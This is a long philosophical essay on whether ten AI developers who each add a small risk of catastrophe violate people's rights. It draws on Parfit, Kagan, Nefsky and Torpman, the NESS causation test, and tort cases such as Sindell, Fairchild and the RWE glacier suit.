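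Her objection may not be the strongest, because the people who gain most from a permission can object to a ban. Suppose AI research would raise a dying patient's chance of a cure by 20 percentage points. The patient could lose more from a ban than a healthy person would lose from a 4.9% risk. Frick calls cases where people's prospects conflict in this way "competitive at the *ex ante* stage". If we compare only the strongest objection on each side, one patient's claim might outweigh the claims of billions of healthy people. The ten developers' permission would then stand even though the total risk was far above 1%.

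A libertarian may also ask why a developer should be bound by what would happen if others did the same. Suppose there is only one developer in the world and its risk is 0.5%. Permitting any developer to run that risk would be dangerous if a hundred did so, but with only one, nobody's total risk is above the 1% limit. It seems excessive to forbid this developer's work because of the risk that hypothetical rivals would add.

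The principle could be narrowed to let a developer run a 0.5% risk only while at most one other developer is doing so. The lone developer could then continue. But whether a developer had broken the rule would depend on what its rivals were doing, which Rabinowitz's independence principle excludes. A fixed limit of 0.1% for each developer would be consistent with that principle, and ten developers could each run that risk without raising anyone's total risk to 1%. But twenty developers could also run it without breaking the limit, and the total would then be about 2%.

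## Contributing to a harm that many cause

A developer may argue that it has little to do with a total risk of 4.9%. It adds about half a percentage point, the total would be far too high even without its share, and if it stopped, another company might do the same work. People have made similar excuses about theft, pollution and dangerous drugs, so philosophers and courts have had to work out what connects one contributor to a harm that many cause.

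### Beans and switches

In a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", the philosopher Jonathan Glover imagines a hundred armed bandits who raid a village where a hundred tribesmen are eating lunch. Each bandit takes and eats one man's lunch. A week later they come back. In the retelling in Futility Closet's *Bean Counting* (2013), they have qualms about a second robbery until they notice that each lunch consists of 100 beans, and that the pleasure of eating one bean is too small for anyone to miss. Each bandit therefore takes one bean from every plate. Together they eat all the beans, and they leave pleased, believing they have done no harm.

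The tribesmen go as hungry as they did the first time. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of course notes, the example persuaded Glover of a Principle of Divisibility, which holds that when a harm becomes noticeable only after many contributions, each contribution counts as a fraction of that harm, not as zero. Each bandit takes a hundredth of a lunch from each of a hundred people, so he still takes one lunch in total.

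Parfit (1984) describes a case of torture in *Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*. In what he calls the Bad Old Days, a thousand torturers each have one victim, who starts the day in mild pain. Each torturer turns the switch on his victim's machine a thousand times. The victim can't notice the effect of any single turn, but by the end he is in severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer exactly as much as before, yet no torturer has made anyone's pain perceptibly worse. Parfit calls them the Harmless Torturers and thinks they are clearly acting wrongly.

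He considers two explanations. Perhaps each torturer makes every victim's pain worse by an amount too small to notice, and a thousand of these increases add up to as much suffering as he used to inflict on one man. Or perhaps each torturer acts wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts severe pain, even if he himself makes nobody's pain worse.

Both explanations are awkward for an individualist. The first requires adding up tiny harms to a thousand different people, even though no single person suffers the total. The second requires blaming a person for what other people do.

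A boundary theory needs neither of them, however. A bandit who takes one bean from each of a hundred plates has stolen from a hundred people, and a torturer has used a machine on a thousand bodies without consent. The size of a bean doesn't matter in a tradition that counts the theft of a pin as a violation. These cases are difficult mainly for people who think that an act must do noticeable harm to be wrong. The developers are a harder case for a boundary theorist who accepts a threshold for risk, because on that view a developer below the threshold violates no one's rights.

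Parfit tests the appeal to groups with another case. One morning only one torturer turns up for work. The victims are already in about as much pain from natural causes as five hundred turns of the switch would produce. He presses the button once. He isn't part of a group that tortures anyone, so if the Harmless Torturers do wrong only as members of a group, he does nothing wrong. Parfit thinks he does act wrongly, because Parfit can't see how it could matter whether someone produces bad effects jointly with other people or with nature.

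The same reasoning applies to the tenth developer. Suppose there were no other developers, but an asteroid had a 4.4% chance of killing everyone. A developer that added its 0.5% to the danger from the asteroid would be doing just what the tenth developer does when it adds 0.5% to the danger from its nine rivals. If Parfit is right, only the amount of danger people already face could count against the tenth developer, not its rivals' guilt.

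### Small chances and sets of acts

One of the five mistakes Parfit identifies is ignoring very small chances when they affect very many people or when someone takes them very many times. He imagines a nuclear engineer who ignores any chance of one in a million or less. If each component in a reactor had a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe, the engineer would ignore all of these risks. A hundred reactors with a thousand such components each would run the risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of a catastrophe within that time would be about 63%.

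Parfit grants that an imperceptible benefit may be no benefit at all, but he holds that a very small chance is still a chance. So whatever the solution to the puzzle of the torturers, the developer cannot excuse itself by claiming that its 0.48 percentage points of risk make no difference. An individualist can accept this without following Parfit in multiplying small chances by the number of people affected.

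Another mistake is to consider only the effects of single acts. Suppose that X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Parfit thinks that, for moral purposes, an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. By this test, neither X nor Y harms the man, because the other's shot would have killed him anyway. Parfit concluded in 1984 that an act that harms no one can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone.

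Parfit limited the set to the *smallest* group of people who would have prevented the harm if they had all acted differently. He specified the smallest group because the man would also have lived if X, Y and the dancer Fred Astaire had all acted differently, but Astaire did not help to kill him.

This picks out X and Y, but with more people there is often no single smallest group. In the earlier example, ten developers' systems are disrupting a society that can absorb seven of them. Any three developers could have prevented a collapse by stopping, so there are 120 smallest groups. In the running example, eight developers would have to stop to bring the total below 1%, so there are 45 smallest groups. Parfit noticed this problem in a rescue where five people do a job that needs only four. He dealt with such cases by considering what each person knows, or has reason to believe, about how many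 others will act.

Four years later Parfit gave up the appeal to sets of acts and wrote that the mistake was his own. In *What We Together Do* (1988), an unpublished draft that he describes as very rough towards the end, he distinguishes what is wrong given all the facts from what is wrong given what the agent had reason to believe. The second is the ordinary sense and the one that matters for blame. If X and Y don't know about each other, each has every reason to think that he is killing a man, so each is as blameworthy as a murderer. If they agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other likely to shoot. The case is less clear if each is certain, without any agreement, that the other will fire. Parfit thinks that blame then depends on why they fired.

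Individualists should prefer Parfit's later view, which holds that only individuals deserve blame because only individuals make decisions. When I ask what *I* should do, other people's conduct is part of the circumstances in which I decide, like the weather. It can affect what I ought to do, but it doesn't make me answerable for what they do.

### Triggers and helping

Other harms from AI may result from the combined actions of many companies, rather than from independent chances of disaster. Ten companies might together fill public debate with so many false stories that people stop believing true ones, even though no single company's output would be enough to do this. Each company can argue more plausibly than a developer in the running example that its own contribution makes no difference.

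In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that one person's purchase might make a difference to a harm that many people cause. Suppose a butcher orders 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Most customers don't affect how many chickens a farm kills, but one in 25 triggers an order for 25 more. Someone who buys a chicken without knowing how many the butcher has sold since his last order therefore causes, on average, the death of one chicken.

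The argument applies to the society that can absorb seven developers' systems but faces a 4.9% risk of collapse from eight or more. Suppose a developer doesn't know how many of its nine rivals will go ahead, and thinks each has an independent 70% chance of doing so. There is about a 27% chance that exactly seven will, in which case its going ahead adds the full 4.9 percentage points of risk. On average, it therefore adds about 1.3 percentage points, which is more than the 1% threshold. If it knew that all nine would go ahead, it would expect to add nothing.

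Kagan also believes that cases like the Harmless Torturers must have a trigger, because if a thousand turns of the switch cause severe pain, some turn must make a difference that the victim can notice. Julia Nefsky rejects this step. A thousand grains of sand may make a heap although no particular grain turned it into one, and pain may be vague in the same way. She relies on a version of Parfit's example of thirsty men in the desert. In the version described in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (Nefsky 2023), ten thousand people can each pour a pint of water into a cart, and the water will then be divided equally among ten thousand men. One person's pint gives each man an extra drop, which seems too little to change how anyone feels. If so, no particular pint has any chance of making the difference, and Kagan's calculation gives zero.

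Parfit argues against the view that relief must be noticeable to be real. Suppose the cart already contains enough water for each man to drink a tenth of a pint, and nobody can notice the effect of one more donation. On this view, the men are no better off after the next donation, or the one after that, and so on until each has a full pint. A full pint would then relieve thirst no better than a tenth of one, which is absurd. We must either accept that pain can become less bad by an amount nobody notices, or deny that "not worse than" carries over from one step to the next. Parfit accepts imperceptible improvements, and points out that people make small mistakes in reporting their own experiences. This seems to me more believable than the alternative, though it means that each pint does each man very little good.

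Nefsky instead argues that an act can help to bring about a result without making a difference to whether the result occurs. Roughly, adding a pint can help if, when you add it, the men might still fail to get relief at least partly because too few people have added water. Your pint is then not superfluous, even if the men would have felt the same without it, though it would be if the cart were already full. On this account, a company contributes to a collapse of public trust if, when it acts, the collapse might still fail to happen because too few companies act the same way.

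Some philosophers think this gives too little reason to act. Fanciullo's *What Is the Point of Helping?* objects to Nefsky's solution. The worry in its title is that if the men will suffer just as much whether or not I give up my water, it is hard to see what I achieve by helping. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, holds that people have a duty to contribute only if they can raise the probability of the result "to an appropriate extent". Each developer can raise everyone's chance of survival by stopping, so the developers meet at least the first part of this condition. Whether 0.48 points is an appropriate extent depends again on where the threshold lies.

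A company might be at fault simply for taking part in a harm, regardless of its own effect. The philosopher Christopher Kutz ties participation to an intention to do one's part in a joint project. That might cover companies that carry out a common plan, but rivals in a race have no joint project of causing a disaster. In any case, Nefsky argues that participation can't explain why people should act if their acts are useless. If my pint of water won't help, pouring it in is not really doing my part. And if expressing concern is enough to do my part, I could hold up a banner and keep my water. Likewise, a developer could count as doing its part by signing an open letter about the dangers of AI, even if it went on building.

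The philosophers Wieland and van Oeveren drop the requirement of an intention. In their view, people participate if they add to whatever causes the harm once there is enough of it, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere. They apply this even to groups that don't exist but could. Nefsky objects that I would then have a reason not to walk down a quiet street, because if everyone in the city did so at once, there would be a stampede. Her objection also applies to a rule that would forbid the lone developer with a 0.5% risk from working because of what would happen if a hundred companies did the same.

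### Two tests of causation

Lawyers usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened without the act. Andreas and Günther, in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*, give a standard counterexample. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a window, the rocks hit at the same time, and either alone would have broken it. Because the window would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, the test implies that neither caused the damage.

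The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS ("necessary element of a sufficient set") test, which avoids this result. Under this test, an act caused a harm if it was a necessary element of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the harm. To apply it to Suzy, we list her throw, the weakness of the glass and the lack of anything in the way, and leave out Billy's rock. Together these conditions are enough to break the window, but they aren't enough without her throw. So she caused the damage, and by the same reasoning so did Billy.

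The two tests give different verdicts on AI developers in several cases:

| What happens | Causes under the but-for test | Causes under the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| One developer's system causes a catastrophe, and the other nine do no harm | That developer | That developer |
| Two developers' systems cause it at the same moment, and either would have been enough | Neither | Both |
| Ten developers' systems cause a collapse for which eight would have been enough | None | All ten |
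| One developer's system causes a catastrophe that a rival's would have caused a month later | None, except of its coming a month early | The first developer |
| All ten run their risks, and nothing goes wrong | None | None |

The NESS test is more convincing in the second and third cases. Sartorio (2023) discusses people who don't know about one another and who together make a difference to an outcome, although none of them makes a difference individually. She says they seem clearly responsible, but it is hard to see how their causal contributions could make them so. The NESS test offers a possible explanation, because under it each person can count as a cause even if they didn't act as a group.

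In the first case, which is closest to the running example, both tests clear nine of the ten developers. This is fair for deciding who is responsible for the catastrophe. But nobody knows in advance which developer will cause it, and because it would kill everyone, nobody could hold that developer responsible afterwards.

The last case shows a limit of both tests, which explain events that have already happened. One could stretch them by treating "the total risk is above 1%" as the effect that needs a cause. Under the but-for test, none of the ten developers is then a cause, because the total would still be 4.4% if any one of them dropped out. Under the NESS test, all ten are causes. Any three developers are enough to push the total above 1%, and any two are not, so each is a necessary element of some sufficient set. But the stretched NESS test counts too many people as causes. Two developers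 create a risk of 0.9975%, so a hobbyist whose project carried a risk of only 0.003% would complete a sufficient set with them and count as a cause just as the large developers do. We would still have to measure the contributions to say how much each developer is responsible for.

### "Another company would build it anyway"

The replacement argument relies on the but-for test. If a rival would have built the same system and run the same risk, people would be in as much danger without the developer. In the fourth case in the table, the argument may show that the developer made the catastrophe happen only a month sooner. But the developer still caused it under the NESS test, because the rival never built its system and only actual conditions can belong to the sufficient set.

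Parfit's 1984 account of harm gives the replacement argument some support. Suppose I can save either J's life or K's arm. Someone else will certainly save J if I don't, but nobody else can help K. Parfit says I should save the arm, since J will live whatever I do. By the same reasoning, a developer that would certainly be replaced makes nobody worse off by building. If it could do some good only by staying in the business, such as persuading a government to set limits, a theory concerned only with results might even imply that it should continue.

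But it matters how certain each contributor is that others will cause the harm anyway. In his 1988 draft, Parfit considers people who each expect enough others to do so. Each ought to hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough of them will, and if holding back can't make things worse. A company can rarely be certain that its rivals won't hold back. Ten developers who all make the replacement argument may also be relying on one another, since stopping alone would achieve little only because the other nine won't stop.

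The replacement argument has much less force in a theory of rights. A thief can't excuse himself by pointing to another thief who was waiting behind him, since the owner has a right that *this* man not take his property. Nozick's side constraints forbid violating a right even to prevent something worse, so they can hardly permit it because somebody else would have done it instead. The argument therefore doesn't excuse work that violates rights, and a developer doesn't need an excuse otherwise. A developer also can't combine the argument with Rabinowitz's independence principle, because that principle disregards rivals' readiness to replace the developer as well as their risks.

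The argument does affect whether force would be worth using. Closing one company protects nobody if another immediately takes over its work, and force that doesn't reduce the danger is hard to justify as self-defence. But this is a reason to restrain the replacement as well, if people are entitled to do so.

### What courts have done

In the English case of *Thorpe v Brumfitt* (1873), several people had been obstructing a passage over which the plaintiff had a right of way. To explain the law, Lord Justice James imagined people each leaving a wheelbarrow in a passage. One wheelbarrow may cause no real inconvenience, but a hundred may cause a great deal. The person with the right of way can stop this, and it is no defence for any of the hundred people to say that his own wheelbarrow does no damage. The court ruled against the obstruction.

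The ten-developer example has nearly the same structure. A contribution that would be harmless on its own becomes a legal wrong because of what others are doing, and each contributor has to stop. The wheelbarrows' owners need not share a plan. But the obstruction was already happening, so the court didn't have to decide whether people may stop a mere risk.

Later cases mostly concern a problem of proof. Such problems often make legal puzzles about causation more confusing, according to the encyclopedia entry *Causation in the Law*. In *Sindell v Abbott Laboratories* (1980), a woman said she had developed cancer because her mother took the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made DES to the same formula, and she couldn't find out which one had supplied her mother. The Supreme Court of California held that if she sued companies that together had a substantial share of the market,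 each would be liable for her damages in proportion to its own share. A company could avoid liability by proving that it couldn't have made the pills her mother took.

A New York court went further in 1989. According to Wright and Puppe (2016), it held that a company that had sold DES for use in pregnancy was liable even if it could prove that it had not harmed the particular plaintiff. An exception would have disrupted the scheme of dividing liability by market share, which they describe as "second-best". The rule made each company pay for its contribution to the danger that the drug posed to everyone, although only people who had been injured could sue.

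In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), workers had breathed asbestos dust while working for more than one careless employer, and later developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Medical science could not show whose dust had caused it. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, allowed the claims because each employer had materially increased the risk of the disease. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the Lords decided that each employer in such a case was liable only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Parliament reversed this for mesothelioma within months, so that a victim could again recover full damages from any one employer.

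These cases come closer to liability for risk, and *Barker* divides damages according to how much risk each defendant added. But the risk had led to a disease, and a worker who had breathed the same dust and stayed healthy could not have recovered damages on this basis. If survivors of an AI catastrophe could still go to court, and nobody could tell which of ten systems had caused it, the *Barker* rule would make each developer pay a tenth of the damages.

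Glover's Principle of Divisibility would support dividing compensation for a harm into shares, but Parfit shows that shares are a poor guide to what someone should do beforehand. Suppose four people can save a hundred trapped miners, and I can either join them or save ten other people by myself. If I join, I can claim a fifth of the credit, or twenty lives. But the four would have saved all the miners without me, and the ten other people would die because I joined. So a company can't decide whether to build a system merely by calculating its share of the harm, though it may still be fair to divide the compensation into shares afterward.

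The most recent of these cases concerns a danger that has not yet led to harm. Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a Peruvian farmer and mountain guide, lives below a glacial lake that climate change has enlarged. He sued the German energy company RWE, which he said had produced just under half a percent of the world's industrial greenhouse gas emissions, and asked it to pay the same share of the cost of protecting his home. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamm dismissed the claim. It found that the chance of a flood reaching his house in the next thirty years was only about 1%, too low to count as an impending danger.

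The court nevertheless rejected the idea that a small share is a complete defence. It said that a large emitter could in principle have to take preventive measures, or pay for them in proportion to its emissions, if the danger to someone's property was serious enough. This part of the judgment did not decide the case, and courts elsewhere need not follow it. But the judges considered how much danger the plaintiff faced before considering what part of it the company would have to answer for, whereas a threshold view of risk starts with each developer's part and leaves out the total.

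### Strict proof against one defendant

Murray Rothbard, an American libertarian economist, would reject most of these decisions. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* (1982), he argues that the law may use force only against someone who has begun an overt act of aggression against another's person or property. He would require the victim to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that this defendant's act harmed him, through a connection as direct as in "A hit B". Probability and statistical correlation are not enough. If a woman with lung cancer sues her husband for smoking, the higher rate among smokers does not prove her case, because many smokers never get the disease and many people with the disease never smoked.

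The claims in *Sindell* and *Fairchild* fail this test because the plaintiffs could not show whose drug or dust had made them ill. Rothbard knew his standard was hard to meet. Critics of pollution law complained that a victim could almost never prove which factory had harmed him. Rothbard replied that if this was true, "we must assent uncomplainingly". He thought it much worse for a court to use force against an innocent person than to let a guilty one go.

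Rothbard holds each of several wrongdoers liable for the whole harm only if they acted in concert. Otherwise, he argues, criminals could dilute their liability by bringing more people into the crime. Factories that separately pollute the same air are each liable only for the damage they have done, and the victims have to prove how much each one caused. Rothbard expects that, under these rules, the victims "generally will be able to accomplish very little". He also rejects lawsuits that bind people who have not chosen to join them, so he could not accept Nozick's group suits if they settled the claims of people who had stayed out.

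Rothbard's rule about acting in concert matters inside an AI company because he holds that only individuals, not corporations, can act. A developer with a thousand engineers might then be a thousand people who each add, on average, a two-thousandth of a percentage point of risk. But if they knowingly work on a project that wrongs people, he can treat them as partners in a joint wrong and hold each responsible for all of it. Ten rival companies are not partners, so the rule does not cover them. The owner in Rabinowitz's factory sale therefore achieves, through honest contracts, the same dilution that Rothbard wanted to deny to criminals.

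Rothbard is even stricter about risk itself. He quotes with approval the legal scholar Randy Barnett, who says that an act must be "more than 'risky'" before anyone may use force to stop it, and that the agent must intend a crime. In Rothbard's view, a law that forces a builder to make an earthquake-prone building safer before it has collapsed is an aggression against the builder. He also denies that people can measure risk objectively, so he would reject both the 4.9% figure and the 0.5% figures used to calculate it. Under his theory, ten developers who intended no harm would be allowed to impose a risk of any size.

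*Imposed Risk Controversies* (Sauer 1982), in the same journal issue, starts from similar concerns but reaches a very different conclusion. Sauer thinks libertarian theories of rights leave questions about imposed risk open. He calls paying for harm afterwards "cold comfort" because the person responsible may have no money and many people would not accept any sum for death. He proposes that courts forbid an activity that imposes an annual risk of serious injury of about one in 100,000 or more, allow it if the risk is one in ten million or less, and look for a compromise around one in a million.

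Sauer also moves the burden of proof. In one example, a stranger buys a farm above the region's drinking water, trucks arrive with drums marked "toxic", and he refuses to explain. Rothbard would make the neighbours wait until they could prove an invasion, whereas Sauer would require them only to convince a judge that they had reasonable grounds for concern. The farmer would then have to show that the risk was acceptable and pay for the hearing. A developer that imposed a 0.5% risk of death in a year would be far over Sauer's limit, so courts could stop it without considering its rivals. But a hundred activities that each carried a risk of one in ten million would all be lawful, although together they would carry a risk of one in 100,000.

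### What an individualist can accept

Rothbard's position fits all three claims of individualism, but so do others. One can agree that each person answers only for his own acts without agreeing that nobody may intervene until a court has certain proof. Requiring that proof makes sense when deciding whom to punish after a harm, but it makes little sense for a danger that would kill everyone, since no trial could follow.

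An individualist can accept the NESS test for harms that have happened, because it depends on whether one person's act was needed to complete a sufficient set, not on what a group did. Other people's acts count as conditions, much as dry grass does when we say that a match caused a fire. Strictly applied, Rabinowitz's independence principle would rule out even this test, but the principle would then be too strict, since it would prevent us from saying that Suzy broke the window.

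Dividing liability by contribution, as in *Barker*, is also acceptable, since each defendant pays only for the risk it added. Rothbard too would make separate polluters pay only their own shares, and he differs from the decision mainly over what the victim has to prove. The *Fairchild* rule, as Parliament restored it, is harder to accept, because an employer may have to pay for illness that other employers caused. An individualist should also be wary of a claim Parfit later abandoned, that people can do wrong merely because their acts belong to a set that together causes harm. Unless the companies agreed on a joint plan, which is itself an act by each of them, the set may be only a list that somebody else has drawn up.

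None of this yet shows that a developer below the threshold does anything wrong. In the running example, the developer adds a real, measurable risk of its own, so it can't defend itself by denying that it makes a difference or by arguing that another developer would have taken its place. Its remaining defence is that adding 0.48 percentage points of risk is permissible. The German court's reasoning would weaken that defence because it starts from the whole danger to one person and then divides the responsibility. But a developer's obligations would then depend partly on its rivals' conduct.

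## Who violates rights when only the total is too high

According to step (2) of the argument about the ten developers, whether there is a violation depends on one agent's acts at a time. This is false if a developer's obligations depend partly on its rivals' conduct, as the German court's reasoning implies. Torpman (2016), in *Libertarianism and Climate Change*, tests the idea with a giant gun whose trigger is so heavy that at least three people have to pull it. A larger group pulls it together, and the bullet kills someone. No one's pull was enough to fire the gun, and no one's was needed, because the others would have fired it anyway. If a person can violate a right only by an act that crosses a boundary on its own, nobody in the group has violated the victim's rights. Torpman finds this sort of result "utterly implausible even from a libertarian point of view".

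It also takes three developers to push the total risk above the 1% threshold. When all ten are at work, the teacher in Lima faces a 4.9% risk of death, and there are at least five possible answers to the question of who violates her rights:

| Who violates her rights | Whom she can complain to | What they should have done instead | What survives of individualism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No one | Nothing different | All three claims |
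| All ten developers | Any of them | Stopped, unless at most one other continued | Only individuals hold rights, and anyone may enforce them, but other people's acts affect what counts as a violation |
| Only the latecomers | The third developer to start and those after it | Stayed out | Only individuals hold rights, and anyone may enforce them, but earlier acts by other people affect what counts as a violation |
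| Only the group | A body that decides for all ten, if there is one | Kept the total below 1% | Only individuals hold rights, but a group can violate them |
| Each developer that refuses a common limit | Those that refuse | Accepted a share of the limit, and held back until there was one | Only individuals hold rights, and each developer answers for its own refusal |

### Nobody

*Rights against Polluters* (Kernohan 1995) gives car exhaust as an example of what Feinberg called accumulative harm. One car does not emit enough to hurt anybody, but the exhaust from many cars can build up to an unhealthy level. A catastrophe that any one developer could cause alone is not an accumulative harm in this sense. In the running example, the risk accumulates instead, reaching a total above 1% that no developer could produce alone.

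Kernohan argues that the leading theories of rights cannot justify protecting people from accumulative harms that affect the public at large. One is H. L. A. Hart's will theory, on which a person with a right controls someone else's duty and can enforce or waive it. The others are the interest theories of David Lyons and Joseph Raz, on which, roughly, a person has a right if others have duties that protect her interests.

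Both kinds of theory connect a right to somebody's duty, and in these cases it is hard to find anyone who has the duty. If one car's exhaust harms nobody, the teacher's interest in clean air seems to be no reason to stop its driver. If the driver has no duty to her, she has nothing to enforce or waive. Kernohan concludes that pollution rules should aim to prevent harm to people's interests rather than to protect their rights. Galvin and Harris (2014), in *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change*, also argue that rights can't explain why individuals have obligations to address problems of this kind, and they think expected utility can't either.

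Kernohan's conclusion would let a government limit the total risk without finding a violator, but only by rejecting step (3), that force requires a violation. Even Feinberg may be unable to accept this conclusion. According to Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, Feinberg held that the need to prevent harm to others is always an appropriate reason for legal coercion, but for this purpose he counted something as a harm only if it violated the person's rights. If nobody violates the teacher's rights, this reason for coercion doesn't apply to her case. Edwards thinks Feinberg had no need to define harm so narrowly.

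Lercher starts from the same work by Hart as Kernohan but reaches a different conclusion. He uses an argument of Hart's to defend a right against pollution. In one of his examples, the pollution from making a useful medical device falls mostly on African Americans. He takes this as evidence that the polluters have violated some individuals' rights, even if nobody can tell whose.

We might similarly say that some of the developers violate the teacher's rights, although we don't know which ones. In Lercher's case, more information about who bore which risks might identify the victims. In the running example, we already know that all ten developers impose equal risks. If some are violators and others are not, something other than risk must distinguish them, such as the order in which they started.

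### All ten developers

In *Libertarianism, Climate Change, and Individual Responsibility*, Torpman (2021) avoids the problem of accumulation by arguing that each person's emissions cross other people's boundaries. Greenhouse gases spread quickly through the air and come into contact with other people and their property. Under a strict libertarian view, this contact crosses a boundary even if it does no harm, just as breaking into a house does even if the owner never notices. Torpman rejects Mack's idea that minor, unintended intrusions cross no boundary. If a man walking his dog happens to scratch your car, he has crossed your boundary, and only your consent or some other justification could excuse him.

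Torpman thinks people do consent to some emissions. Someone who freely does a certain type of thing implicitly permits others to do it to the same extent. Since everyone has to breathe and eat, everyone permits the emissions people need for subsistence. Anyone who emits more than this without offsetting it violates the rights of people who emit less. Torpman reaches this conclusion without adding one person's emissions to another's.

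His account of consent has an odd result for AI. The teacher has never imposed a 0.5% risk of death on anybody, so she hasn't permitted the developers to impose one on her. But each developer does impose this risk, and so implicitly permits the other nine to impose it too. The developers therefore can't complain about the risks they impose on one another, though everyone else can complain about the risks the developers impose on them.

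The rest of the argument is harder to apply to AI, because a molecule reaches other people's bodies and a risk may not. In his dissertation, Torpman takes libertarianism to be a theory about actual crossings. On his view, a risk that leads to no harm is impermissible only if, without people's consent, it restricts their liberty or affects them psychologically. If someone releases poisonous gas just outside your closed window, you are no longer free to open it without breathing the gas, even if you never try. The developers leave the teacher free to do everything she could do before. They may frighten her, but as Nozick found, it is hard to trace such fear to any one of them.

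Another argument that all ten violate rights appeals to complicity. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for what the group does, however little difference each of them makes. One of his examples is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945, in which no single airman's contribution mattered much. On this account, a developer could be accountable for the whole 4.9% risk, but only if the ten shared a project as the airmen did, and developers racing against each other don't share one.

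On Peter Vallentyne's account, as Torpman explains it, people are partly responsible for an outcome to the extent that their choices raised its chance, even if they shared no intention. This would explain the giant gun case, since each extra hand on the trigger makes a shot more likely. Torpman objects that almost any act raises the chance of somebody else's wrongdoing. Even a lecture on how to act rightly will lead a few listeners to do wrong. On this account, the developers' responsibility also depends on how we describe the outcome. Each raises the chance that *some* developer destroys humanity, but if the risks are independent, no developer raises the chance that a particular rival does.

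If all ten developers violate rights, the first two to start become violators because of what others do. Suppose only two developers are working on Monday, and a third starts on Tuesday. All three would then violate the teacher's rights, though the first two are doing the same thing they did on Monday, when she had no complaint.

This is less strange if the first two developers can still stop. A motorist may have to slow down when children come out of school, even though her speed was permissible a minute earlier. It is harder to accept if the first two have published models that nobody can recall, because they would acquire a duty to hold back only after they had lost the ability to do so. Torpman treats inability to avoid a crossing as the most obvious justification for it, so perhaps only developers that are still adding risk violate rights.

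Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, gives a reason for asking more people to hold back than the problem strictly requires. A rule that applies only to the smallest group that could prevent a harm fails whenever one member disobeys, and some people always disobey. This is a reason to ask all ten to stop, even though that may also seem excessive when eight would be enough.

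Suppose each developer independently has a 90% chance of obeying. If a rule tells eight particular developers to stop, all eight must obey to bring the total down to 1% or less, and the chance of that is only 43%. If the rule tells all ten to stop, the total falls to 1% or less as long as no more than two disobey, and the chance of that is 93%.

A developer could also try to stay in business by offsetting its risk, as Torpman allows emitters to do. Suppose it gives its nine rivals a safety method that reduces each one's risk from 0.5% to 0.44%. The total risk is then about 4.37%, slightly less than the 4.41% it would be without this developer. Its work leaves the teacher no worse off overall, though her risk is still far above 1%.

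If all ten are violators, the teacher may stop any of them first. But once she has stopped eight, the remaining two no longer violate her rights. By choosing whom to stop first, she therefore decides who stays in business, and Nozick thinks nobody has the right to make that choice.

### Only the latecomers

One could instead say that only the third developer, which starts on Tuesday, does wrong. It pushes the total from just below the limit to above it, and the seven that start later raise it further. On this view, the first two developers are not responsible for their rivals' decisions. Rabinowitz's independence principle still rules this out, because the third developer's 0.5% risk would be permissible if the first two were not already at work.

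This verdict depends heavily on who started first. Suppose the third developer has found a much safer method and runs a risk of only 0.1%. It still raises the total to about 1.1%, so it violates the teacher's rights, while the first two, each five times as dangerous, do not. Developers that expected this rule would hurry to start before they were ready. Theories of property often favour whoever came first, but Torpman doubts that past emissions give anyone a right to go on emitting.

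Kahn objects to rules that single people out by luck. In her example, twenty people release one chemical into a lake, thirty release a second and forty release a third. Each chemical is harmless alone, but together they form a gas that kills six people. If we blame the smallest group that could have prevented the deaths, as Parfit once proposed, we blame only the twenty who released the first chemical. Kahn thinks this is unfair because the others have much the same connection to the deaths.

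A developer may likewise come third by bad luck, for instance because its computers arrived a month late. A defender could reply that the third developer can at least see that two others are already at work and choose a different business, whereas the twenty people at the lake may not know how many others are releasing each chemical.

Blaming only the developers who arrive late doesn't work if all ten start on the same morning. None of them is late, yet the total risk is 4.9%. Someone defending this view must then say either that nobody violates rights or that all ten do, and both answers suggest that the order of arrival is unimportant in the original case too.

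It is also unclear whether the order of companies or the order of models should count. If every new model adds a risk of its own, the order of the models matters more. The first company's second model may appear after its rivals' first ones, making that company a latecomer, so an early start protects a company only until its next release. The two original developers could also violate rights by expanding. If one of them raised its risk from 0.5% to 0.6%, the total would be about 1.1% even without a newcomer.

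### Only the group

Perhaps the ten developers together violate the teacher's rights although none of them does so separately. Torpman thinks libertarians must reject this, because in their view whatever a group does consists of what its members do. But when we say that a company imposes a 0.5% risk, we already treat it as a single agent, counting the work of perhaps a thousand employees as its act. Anyone who accepts this but denies that the ten companies can violate rights together has to explain why a company can be an agent if a group of companies can't.

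The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer an answer in *Group Agency* (2011). Roughly, a group is an agent if it has its own beliefs and goals and can act on them. In practice it needs some procedure that turns its members' views into a single view. People can hold such a group responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can judge the options and controls which one it takes.

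A company with a working board can meet these conditions, but ten rival companies can't, because they have no way to settle on a common view about how much risk to run. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, whom Torpman quotes, contrasts orchestras and political parties with the drivers of gas-guzzling cars. Members of an orchestra plan together and adjust to one another to achieve a common goal, while the drivers usually do none of this. AI developers are somewhere in between, because they may follow one another's work closely and adjust to it, but if they are racing, each does so to win rather than to achieve a common goal.

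Joint commitments make the ten companies a group agent only if those commitments create a way to decide as a group. Suppose each company signs a statement promising to test its models and set its own limits. Nobody then decides how much risk the ten companies create in total. Suppose instead that they set up a council that estimates the total risk, votes on which projects may continue and can shut down the others. If this council allowed a total risk of 4.9%, it would violate the teacher's rights, and she would have someone to complain to. A council that could only give advice would understand the danger but not control it.

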